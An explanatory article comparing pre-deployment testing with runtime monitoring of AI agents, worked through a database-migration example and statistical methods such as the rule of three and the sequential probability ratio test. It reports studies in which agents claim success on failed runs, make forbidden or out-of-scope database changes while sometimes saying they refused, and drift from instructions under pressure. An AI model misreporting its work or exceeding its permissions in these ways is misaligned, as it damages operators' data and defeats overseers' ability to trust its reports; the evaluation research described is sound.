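# One-time evaluation and continuous runtime monitoring of long-running AI agents

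## What a one-time check and a running monitor do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result, until it finishes its task or stops without finishing it. Its operator can test it once beforehand and rely on the result, or monitor it while it works. The choice depends largely on how soon a monitor can detect trouble, for a given number of false alarms, and whether that is soon enough to prevent the harm.

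A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last. A step is one action, such as a tool call, and its result.

### A migration in 1,000 steps

Suppose an online shop gives an agent write access to move its order records into a new database layout. In steps 1 to 200, the agent studies the old tables, writes a conversion script and tests it on a copy. In steps 201 to 900, it converts the records, one batch per step, while the shop keeps using the old tables. It switches the shop to the new tables at step 940, deletes the old ones at step 950, and then cleans up. The numbers are invented, but it is common for an agent to make a long series of similar, harmless-looking writes and then take a few actions that are hard to undo.

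Here are two ways this could go wrong. In the price error, the agent edits its script at step 400 after a timeout, and from then on the script writes prices in cents into a column that the shop reads as euros. In the lost table, the agent runs short of disk space at step 600 and deletes the table of customer addresses, mistaking it for a temporary copy.

A one-time check happens before the real migration starts. The shop has the agent migrate, say, fifty copies of old databases, compares each result with the correct one, and approves the agent if enough of them match. The check can be very thorough, since testers can inspect a finished database row by row and a failed test migration does no harm. But it only gives the shop a success rate. If the agent succeeds in 98 percent of migrations, approving it is reasonable, but the shop still doesn't know whether the run now at step 400 is among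 the 2 percent that fail.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) traces part of the difficulty to classical software testing, which treats correctness as something testers establish before release. But an agent's behaviour unfolds over a long run and can drift because of its memory, updates and changing workflows. Of the 262 papers in the survey, 105 deal mainly with how agents behave in evaluations and only 14 with whether a validation still holds over time.

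A commit check sits between the agent and the database and tests each action on its own before it takes effect. It works well against the lost table, because a rule that no table may be deleted without a fresh backup blocks the command at step 600. It does little against the price error, because each of the 500 or so bad writes goes to the right table, in the right format, with permission. Runtime guards of this kind also need a written specification of what counts as unsafe, as Dubey (2026) points out in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The test can be statistical instead of a fixed rule. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites CORA, a system that decides whether to execute an action or abstain under an explicit risk budget.

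A related design checks once at the start of every run. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gave a desktop agent a read-only inspection stage before any action that changes something. The agent refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

A running monitor reads the agent's steps and their results as they arrive, and can raise an alarm at any step. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the monitor adds each new event to the record and checks every safety property against the record so far. If a property fails, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its work or calls a person. If the record doesn't yet show whether a property holds, the monitor adds one to a counter and continues. Catching the price error requires something like this, because the evidence is spread over many steps: a few failed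 spot checks, an odd average, the agent repeatedly opening the same script. For the lost table, the monitor is at least one step too late, because it reads the result of the deletion only after the table is gone.

How much damage an alarm can prevent depends on when it comes. If the alarm for the price error comes at step 430, the shop is still running on its old tables and has about thirty batches to redo. At step 945, customers are already seeing wrong prices, but the old tables still exist. After step 950, the shop depends on its backups. After an alarm, Dubey's system returns the run to its last fact-gathering step and tries again from there. If the agent has been writing to a live database, someone also has to undo those writes.

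An agent's own reports can be useless as a warning of failure, although asking for them takes less work than running a monitor. Kumar and colleagues ran their agent on 361 desktop tasks, and 64 of its 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. None ended with the agent declaring failure. They found no sign of strategic deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on its reports.

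Even an independent monitor can read only the record of a run. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that if two runs can leave the same record but deserve different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can certify every run correctly. Its example is a coding agent that has to update a particular service and can reach it only through an alias. In the migration, the agent might write to a connection named "orders" that someone has pointed at the wrong server, and the log would look the same as if the server were the right one. Whether such pairs of runs exist depends on the deployment, and useful statistical guarantees remain possible for narrower kinds of drift.

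### False alarms, missed failures and delay

Dubey models a run as a series of steps from 1 to *T*. Either the run is healthy throughout, or trouble begins at some unknown step *τ*, after which the pattern of steps changes and the run ends in failure. At each step *t*, the monitor computes a score using only the steps up to *t*, and it raises an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold.

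An alarm while the agent is behaving acceptably is a false alarm. A problem that begins but triggers no alarm before the run ends is a missed failure. If an alarm does follow, the detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the problem to the alarm. For the price error, an alarm at step 430 has a delay of 30. An alarm at step 960 also counts as a detection, but with a delay of 560 it is of very little use to the shop.

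Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens delays and increases misses. For example, one setting of the monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), replayed on a coding agent's runs, raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 percent of the failures.

Researchers count false alarms in different units, so their figures are hard to compare. Dubey and Kumar and colleagues limit the share of healthy runs in which any alarm goes off. Classical change-detection theory mostly uses the average run length to false alarm, which is the mean number of healthy steps before a false alarm. If that average is 10,000 steps and false alarms come at a steady rate, they will interrupt about one in ten healthy migrations of 1,000 steps.

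Delay is harder to measure, because someone has to decide when the trouble began. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses as its starting point the first critical error that the agent never corrects and that is associated with the final failure. A wrong column name that the agent fixes five steps later does not count. The definition is sensible, but it can be applied only to a complete failed run. In that paper a language model does the labelling, so any delay computed from the labels includes that model's mistakes. Many studies lack such labels and report a different measure. For example, the alarms of Kumar and colleagues came a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs that they caught. This figure is the time left to intervene, and the delay before the alarm could have been two steps or fifty.

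### Weighing the evidence: the likelihood ratio

Healthy migrations have bad steps too, so a monitor needs a way to weigh them. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations are under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose 5 percent of steps return an error when a migration is healthy, and 20 percent do when it has gone wrong. An error has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, which is evidence that the migration has gone wrong. A clean step has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, which is weak evidence that it is healthy. If the steps are independent, the ratios multiply, so three errors in ten steps give 4³ × 0.84⁷, or about 19. Three errors in twenty steps give about 3.4, and ten clean steps give 0.18.

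The probability of trouble after a ratio of 19 depends on how common trouble was to begin with. It is 95 percent only if half of all migrations were already in trouble. If one migration in a hundred is in trouble at this point, the odds of trouble are 1 to 99 before the ten steps and about 19 to 99 after them, a probability of 16 percent. A shop that halted every run at this level would stop about five healthy migrations for each one in trouble.

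Adding logarithms is easier in practice than multiplying ratios. The sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding when a tester has seen enough data, and CUSUM, a method for detecting changes in a stream of data, both keep a running total of these logarithms.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but agents' errors come in clusters. One dropped connection can produce ten errors in a row, and treating them as independent gives a ratio of about a million when there has been only one event. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, therefore suggests looking for changes in how each observation depends on the ones before it. The calculation also requires a description of what failing runs look like, here the 20 percent figure, but agents can fail in ways nobody has recorded. Dubey's monitors don't need such a description. They learn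 from healthy runs alone and score how far each new step departs from that baseline, so they measure how unusual a step is, which doesn't always mean that something is wrong.

### Three time scales

The price error is a change within a run. The delay in detecting it is measured in steps, and an alarm can still come in time to save the job that triggered it.

An agent can also change between runs. Perhaps the shop's software supplier uses it for twenty migrations a month and the results slowly get worse, because newer customers have messier databases than the rehearsal copies, or because notes in the agent's memory lead it to repeat bad habits from earlier jobs. Xie mostly writes about change on this scale, treating each completed interaction as a scored data point and asking, "Has the system's behavior changed?" An alarm may lead to an audit, recalibration or the suspension of a feature,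 but it comes too late for the jobs that revealed the change.

An agent can also change after a model or tool update. The operator often knows the date of the update, and the obvious response is to test again. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, separates continuous monitoring from calendar-based review, scheduled challenges, and reassessment after an event such as an update, because they run at different intervals and establish different things.

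The main subject here is change within a run, but an update to the agent can make a monitor outdated along with the original check, because the monitor's baseline comes from a particular agent. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs of one model and applied it to another, it did about as well as chance until he recalibrated it.

### Why longer tasks make the question pressing

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 report, puts the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

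METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that agents work alone for 27 hours. It reports that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. There is therefore no fixed conversion from hours to steps. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

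Still, people can now hand over work that would take a professional more than three days, and half the attempts fail on tasks at the edge of the horizon. METR reports that an older model, GPT-5, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A rehearsal of the same task would be enough to predict the result for the first two groups. Monitoring the run can add information for the last group, because the outcome varies from run to run.

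Longer tasks also make rehearsals take more time. A METR evaluation on an earlier set of tasks, most of them much shorter than 27 hours, takes six runs per task, about a thousand runs in total, and at least one to two weeks. METR does not publish a time horizon for 99 percent reliability because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones. A shop that wants 99 percent reliability from its migration agent would have to gather the evidence itself through repeated long rehearsals.

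## How a check before deployment reaches its verdict

### A fixed number of runs

The simplest one-time check fixes the number of test runs in advance and approves the agent if none of them fails. If every run has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time would get through the shop's fifty rehearsal migrations without a failure about 8 percent of the time. A clean record is therefore compatible with some failures later on, but it does make high failure rates implausible. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate:

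upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

An agent with a failure rate above 3/*n* has less than one chance in twenty of completing *n* runs without a failure. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit | 3/*n* | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time gets this record |
|---|---|---|---|
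| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Lowering the failure-rate limit tenfold requires about ten times as many test runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of at most one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs with no failures.

The limit applies to one run, but the risk over a whole deployment grows with the number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines this for tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. With the same record of failed attempts, the upper limit on the agent's chance of success stayed below 1 percent for 169 further attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if it kept its progress.

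Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good agents. The shop would accept an agent that fails in 2 percent of migrations, but that agent has only a 36 percent chance of passing all fifty rehearsals. The shop can allow a few failures if it does more runs. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies trained by trial and error, reports that the required number of runs grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one. It suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but it requires a statistical test designed for deciding whether to continue after seeing the results.

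Suppose the shop wants to approve agents that fail 2 percent of the time and reject those that fail 10 percent of the time, with at most a 5 percent chance of either mistake. The smallest fixed-length test that does this takes 89 runs and approves an agent that fails at most four of them.

All these numbers depend on the runs being independent. Suppose the shop rehearses thirty times on each of ten old databases, for 300 runs in total. If 10 percent of all databases have an oddity that always makes the agent fail, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten has it, and then all 300 runs can be clean. With 300 different databases, the shop would almost certainly see the problem.

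Testers can also make each run more informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test procedure that triggers harmful output 90 percent of the time if a model is unsafe and 10 percent of the time if it is safe. One clean result from that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts used to tell a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. Similarly, the shop could leave too little disk space on its rehearsal machines, because a full disk leads to the lost table. But it can only provoke failures it has thought of, and the results no longer directly show the failure rate of normal migrations.

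### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

A test with a fixed number of runs wastes some of them when the result is clear early. If the first five runs fail, the shop doesn't need the other 84. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the evidence after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the agent.

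The tester first chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, along with two error rates. The first, α, is the chance of rejecting an agent with the acceptable rate. The second, β, is the chance of approving an agent with the unacceptable rate. For the shop, the failure rates are 2 and 10 percent and both error rates are 5 percent. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
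2. After each run, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A failure is five times as probable at the 10 percent rate as at the 2 percent rate, so it adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61. A clean run adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085.
3. Reject the agent if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 19, which is about 2.94. Approve it if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), which is about −2.94.
4. If the total is still between the two boundaries, do another run.

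If no run fails, the shop approves the agent after 35 runs. One failure cancels the evidence of about 19 clean runs, so approval then takes 55 runs. With two failures, it takes 75. The shop rejects the agent if it fails twice in the first five runs or three times in the first 25.

The boundaries limit how often the test reaches the wrong verdict. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as probable at the 10 percent rate as at the 2 percent rate. The test therefore rejects 2 percent agents at most one nineteenth as often as it rejects 10 percent agents, or at most about 5 percent of the time. The same reasoning limits wrong approvals at the lower boundary. These limits hold however long the test lasts, so the shop can look at the results after every run. Looking that often would raise the error rates of an ordinary fixed test.

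Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives an approximate formula for the average length of the test when the acceptable rate is the true one:

average number of runs ≈ [α ln((1 − β)/α) + (1 − α) ln(β/(1 − α))] / (average change in the total per run)

With the shop's settings, the formula's numerator is −2.65. If an agent has a 2 percent failure rate, each run changes the total by an average of 0.02 × 1.61 − 0.98 × 0.085, or about −0.051. Dividing −2.65 by −0.051 gives an average test length of about 52 runs. The corresponding formula for an agent with a 10 percent failure rate gives about 31 runs. The fixed test needs 89 runs in both cases.

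Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs the fewest runs on average, at either of the two chosen failure rates, of any test with error rates at least as low. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it needs at least 50 percent fewer runs in many cases than a test with a fixed number of runs. The shop needs about 42 percent fewer runs for a good agent and 65 percent fewer for a bad one.

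The proof does not cover agents that fail at a rate between the two. At a true rate of 5 percent, the running total has almost no tendency to rise or fall. By a similar approximation, the shop's test then takes about 63 runs on average, and it approves and rejects roughly equally often. That is still shorter than the fixed test of 89 runs, but with other settings the average at intermediate rates can exceed the fixed test's length. Individual tests can also take many more runs than average. A shop with a limited budget therefore needs a maximum number of runs and a plan for what to do if it reaches that number without a verdict.

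The cost rises steeply as the two failure rates get closer. With both error rates still at 5 percent, Wald's formulas give:

| Acceptable and unacceptable rates | Clean runs needed to approve | Average runs at the acceptable rate | Average runs at the unacceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 35 | 52 | 31 |
| 2% and 5% | 95 | 218 | 163 |
| 2% and 4% | 143 | 418 | 334 |
| 2% and 3% | 288 | 1,365 | 1,196 |

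Halving the gap from two percentage points to one makes the test more than three times as long, because each run then provides very little evidence about which rate is true. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a different test, used to compare ways for an agent to recover from a failure. When the success rates of these methods differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, certifying the best one would have taken hundreds or thousands of runs for each method.

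The tester has to choose the gap, because mathematics alone cannot determine it. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists this as a limitation of sequential testing, since the choice often takes statistical or specialist knowledge. For the shop, the choice depends on how much damage a failed migration would do compared with the effort of another rehearsal. The agent also has to stay the same throughout the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which uses a Bayesian stopping rule, warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if the model changes during an evaluation or if the tester chooses later test items based on earlier results.

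### AgentAssay: sequential tests for changed agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check for regressions, which are drops in an agent's quality after someone changes its prompt, tools or model. The aim is to reduce the cost of testing. Running 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, so a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 for a complex run on an expensive model.

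AgentAssay returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In its fixed-length mode, it calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85 percent and the agent passes 90 percent of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval is about 79 to 96 percent, so the result is inconclusive. It remains inconclusive after 100 runs, and the agent passes after 200. A test that only compared the observed pass rate with the required rate would have passed the agent after 50 runs, even though its true pass rate could plausibly have been 80 percent.

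In the sequential mode, the test compares the required pass rate with a lower rate that would count as a regression. Bhardwaj works through an example with rates of 90 and 80 percent, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm about a regression and a 10 percent chance of missing one. The paper's formulas give about 54 runs for a sequential test, whether the agent is healthy or has got worse, which is about half of the roughly 109 runs the example gives for a fixed test. The example's own figures for the sequential test differ from the formulas, at 52 runs for a healthy agent and 34 for one that has got worse.

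The measured saving was larger. Across four models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code), the sequential test stopped after 22 runs where the fixed test used 100, a saving of 78 percent. But the pass rate was 100 percent throughout. With no failures, the test always approves after the minimum number of runs, so the number did not vary. Like the 35 clean runs in the shop's test, the 22 runs follow from the settings. The experiment confirms that sequential testing needs few runs for agents that never fail. It did not measure how quickly the test catches an agent that has got worse, because the pass rate never dropped. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately introduced regressions.

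AgentAssay can also compare how agents work, using features such as the number of steps, the tools chosen and the length of the output. This comparison detected changes in behaviour 86 percent of the time, while pass-rate tests detected none. The agents were still passing, so these were differences in working style, not known failures. They could be a reason to investigate, but an agent that solves the same task in a new way may have improved.

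Another mode reuses recorded runs, for a reported saving of 100 percent. According to the paper, it cannot replace live regression tests of a new version, which has no recorded runs yet. The tasks were much shorter than the shop's migration. No model averaged more than about 560 tokens per run, or a few hundred words, and Bhardwaj did not test agents that take hundreds of steps.

### Damage that occurs only in some runs

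Every test so far depends on the same task sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. If an agent always failed on certain tasks, testers could run each task once and list the dangerous ones. Khurdi (2026) examined whether damage by agents follows that pattern in *No Task Fails Every Time*. The study covers 2,128 runs by nine models from six families, on 20 tasks in a simulated business system for customer service and IT support. In the main experiments, each model attempted 14 of the tasks 8 times each and the other six 16 times each, except that three models attempted one of those six 32 times.

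Each run started from a fresh copy of the database. Before the simulation deleted its data, a program saved the final database and compared it with the original row by row. Any change that the task did not permit counted as damage, while a wrong result within the permitted changes counted only as a failed task. The scoring did not use a language model.

In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an IT incident and move a planned system change to its next stage. The change needs approval from a review board, but the database has no record of it, so the agent should reopen the incident and leave the change alone. All nine models caused damage on this task in at least one run. Among the models with at least 16 runs, the damage rate ranged from 1 in 16 for two of them to 12 in 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

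Llama 3.3 70B also produced a refusal message in each of those 12 runs, although it had made the forbidden change. A tester reading only its messages would have marked all 12 runs as safe. The simulation's own success checks were little better on this task. Khurdi held out three models, which were not used to design the study. The checks marked 18 of these models' 20 damaging runs as successes because they covered only the columns the task was about. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends finding out how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

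No model caused damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. To measure how often a single test run would miss damage, Khurdi took every pair of a model and a task with at least one damaging run and averaged the share of runs without damage. The four models used for development had 13 such pairs, and a single run would have missed the damage 80 percent of the time.

The miss rate on the held-out models was 57.5 percent, but it came from only five pairs, and Khurdi's plan, fixed in advance, required at least eight for confirmation. The plan was also unclear about how to average the pairs. Giving more weight to pairs with more damaging runs lowers the rate to 49.4 percent. One of the five pairs had more runs ending in technical errors than the plan allowed, and excluding it raises the equally weighted rate to 62.5 percent. With so few pairs, the held-out data can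 support little more than a range of roughly 50 to 60 percent.

These rates apply to one run of one task already known to cause damage. A real audit would try all 20 tasks, and its chance of finding damage depends heavily on the model. The last column below is calculated from Khurdi's counts and assumes that the observed rates are the true rates.

| Model | Tasks with damage, out of 20 | Chance that one run of each task shows no damage |
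|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 94% |

A quick audit would usually detect the problem in the two least capable models in the table but miss it in the other four. The more capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, and when only one task in 20 is dangerous, the audit detects the problem only if its single run of that task goes wrong. Khurdi cautions that the models also differ in their training, so capability may not be the cause of the difference.

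In a part of the study that Khurdi labels exploratory, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, or about 16 percent. At that rate, four runs are more likely than not to all be free of damage, and it takes about 18 runs to bring the chance of an audit with no damage below 5 percent. Five events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The study's confidence interval extends from 5.3 to 32.8 percent, so the audit would need about 56 runs at the lower end and 8 at the upper.

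### Whether an audit can certify an agent

Khurdi argues that there is no list of dangerous tasks to find, and that a clean audit was likely even for pairs that do cause damage, and concludes that "pre-deployment task audits cannot certify an action-taking agent".

This argument is convincing for audits with one run per task, but repeated runs are a good way to find intermittent failures. Khurdi's own study made 8 to 32 attempts per task and found damage in all nine models. Running each of the 20 tasks 18 times would take 360 runs, and if all were clean, the upper limit on the harm rate for each task would be about 15 percent. Kaur argues more generally against dismissing such tests. At a harm rate of 1 percent, 299 independent trials are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying an agent as safe below 5 percent, and many existing safety benchmarks deal with harms at least that common.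 Rare harms are harder to test for. Even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 200,000.

Repeated runs can certify that an agent's failure rate is below a stated limit, but no finite number of runs can guarantee that it will never cause damage. The number of clean runs needed is about three divided by the limit. For damage in no more than 1 run in 1,000, that is about 3,000 clean runs per task, or 60,000 for Khurdi's 20 tasks. Few operators would pay for that many runs, which is a practical reason for the commit check that Khurdi proposes.

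The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Khurdi designed 16 of the 20 tasks to produce damage in some runs but not others, for example by including customers with similar names or instructions that an agent could read too broadly. The other four were meant to produce almost no damage. This design was reasonable for studying intermittent damage, but it cannot show how common such damage is in ordinary work. The 80 percent miss rate comes from the development models, two of which Khurdi had used to adjust the tasks' difficulty.

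It also makes the absence of tasks that fail every time less surprising. An all-or-nothing pattern could still have appeared, and Khurdi had committed in advance to reporting it. But the held-out evidence is five damaging pairs, none of which failed every time. The zero-failure bound for *n* = 5 is 45 percent, so nearly half of all such pairs could fail every time without contradicting the result. All the runs also used the same setting for randomness in the models' output, and Khurdi expects that randomness to be the immediate cause of most of the variation between runs.

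The damage also varied in seriousness. In the same 18 runs that the simulation's checks marked as successes, the models did not alter the status of the unapproved change but edited something else without permission, such as its description or closing notes. In 9 of 16 runs of another task, however, Mistral Small 24B deleted records outside the task's scope. An operator who found either problem through repeated runs would know which permission to remove before deployment, even without a precise estimate of how often the agent would misuse it.

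## Why a passed check can stop describing the agent

The shop's rehearsals give it a limit on the failure rate, which applies to real migrations only if four conditions hold. The shop has to run the same system, with the same model, prompt, tools and permissions. The databases and servers have to resemble those in the rehearsals. The runs have to be about as long as the rehearsals were. The agent also has to behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

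In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) used automated checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work to measure how much a test result can depend on the cases tested. After they repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work, which gives an upper limit of about 1.8 percent on the share of bad work that gets through. When they introduced new types of damage without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3 percent. The limit applied to the first types of damage, which had also guided the repairs, but not to the new ones.

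### Longer runs give failure more chances

An agent's risk can grow without any change in the agent. The hazard is the probability that a failure begins at the next step, given that none has begun. If the hazard *h* is the same at every step, the earlier calculation for repeated test runs also works for the *T* steps of a single run:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, it fails in 2 percent of 20-step runs and 63 percent of 1,000-step runs. To keep the risk at 1 percent over 1,000 steps, the chance of failing at each step has to be about 1 in 100,000.

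Suppose the shop saves time by rehearsing on tiny databases, so that each of its fifty rehearsals takes only 20 steps. Together they contain 1,000 steps, as many as one real migration. An agent with a hazard of 0.001 per step has a 37 percent chance of completing all fifty without a failure, although it would fail in most real migrations. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean steps only show that the hazard is probably below 0.003, and an agent with that hazard fails in 95 percent of 1,000-step runs. With fifty full-length rehearsals, the shop would almost certainly see a failure.

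### Whether the hazard is constant

The evidence on real agents comes mostly from METR's tasks, with length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord suggests the model fits because long tasks have many parts that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

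The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes 50 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. An agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success would therefore reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. A hazard that falls as a task goes on would produce a gap like that. Hamilton (2026) examined this possibility by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard model of failure over time:

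probability of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. But the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's, and Ord notes that its 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve.

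A more basic problem is that these curves can appear to show a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 5 percent per minute and the other half 0.1 percent. As task length increases from zero to ten minutes, the average success rate falls by 21 percentage points, to 79 percent. Between 100 and 110 minutes, it falls by less than one point, because the agent already fails nearly all the high-hazard tasks of that length. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a sufficiently shallow success curve of METR's type is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks.

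Zhao estimated *k* by comparing how often an agent succeeds in two runs of the same task with how often it succeeds in one run of a similar task twice as long. If the hazard is constant, the two rates should be equal. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the longer task is more dangerous than the first, so succeeding twice at the short task is easier.

In METR's public data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard by this method. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for five leading models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the estimates for nine of the ten leading models also pointed to a rising hazard when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on.

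These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data, including that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are not inherently harder per minute than short ones. METR's data do not include the same task at different lengths, so a value of *k* above 1 could mean that errors compound during a run, or only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them.

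Uncertainty about *k* greatly affects extrapolation. Suppose an agent fails in 2 percent of 20-step rehearsals and steps can be treated like minutes. The predicted failure rate over 1,000 steps is 19 percent if *k* is 0.6, 63 percent if *k* is 1, and over 99 percent if *k* is 1.5. A constant hazard (*k* = 1) is a reasonable first guess, but the shop would learn more from a few full-length rehearsals than from a better formula.

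### Behaviour that changes during a run

An agent can also follow its instructions at the start of a run and later stop, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced a way to measure it in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio for 30 simulated quarters with one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pressed it towards another, such as cutting emissions. The drift score compares its investments with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80 percent of its budget into stocks that suit the goal and the pressured agent puts in 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

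The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profit. A more emphatic instruction reduced the drift considerably. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Newer models do much better in this simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it ten times per model and found practically no drift over 30 quarters, except in the older GPT-4o mini. The study also had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer experiment where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Several other models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the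 unsuitable stocks they had inherited. An agent could therefore pass the shop's rehearsals, which all start from an untouched database, and still do badly when it takes over a half-finished migration containing someone else's mistakes.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests per run, in random order, with ten runs for each combination of model and condition. In one condition, the instructions told the agent to save time by not rechecking users' login tokens, while comments in the code presented rechecking as a security requirement. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of ten runs.

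The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end cannot explain the increase. But the agent also read more of the persuasive comments as the run continued, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of pressure. The models mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which some operators might prefer, but Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy under pressure. Saebo and colleagues conclude that operators cannot rely on an initial compliance check. For GPT-5 mini, a test with one or two requests would have missed nearly all the violations.

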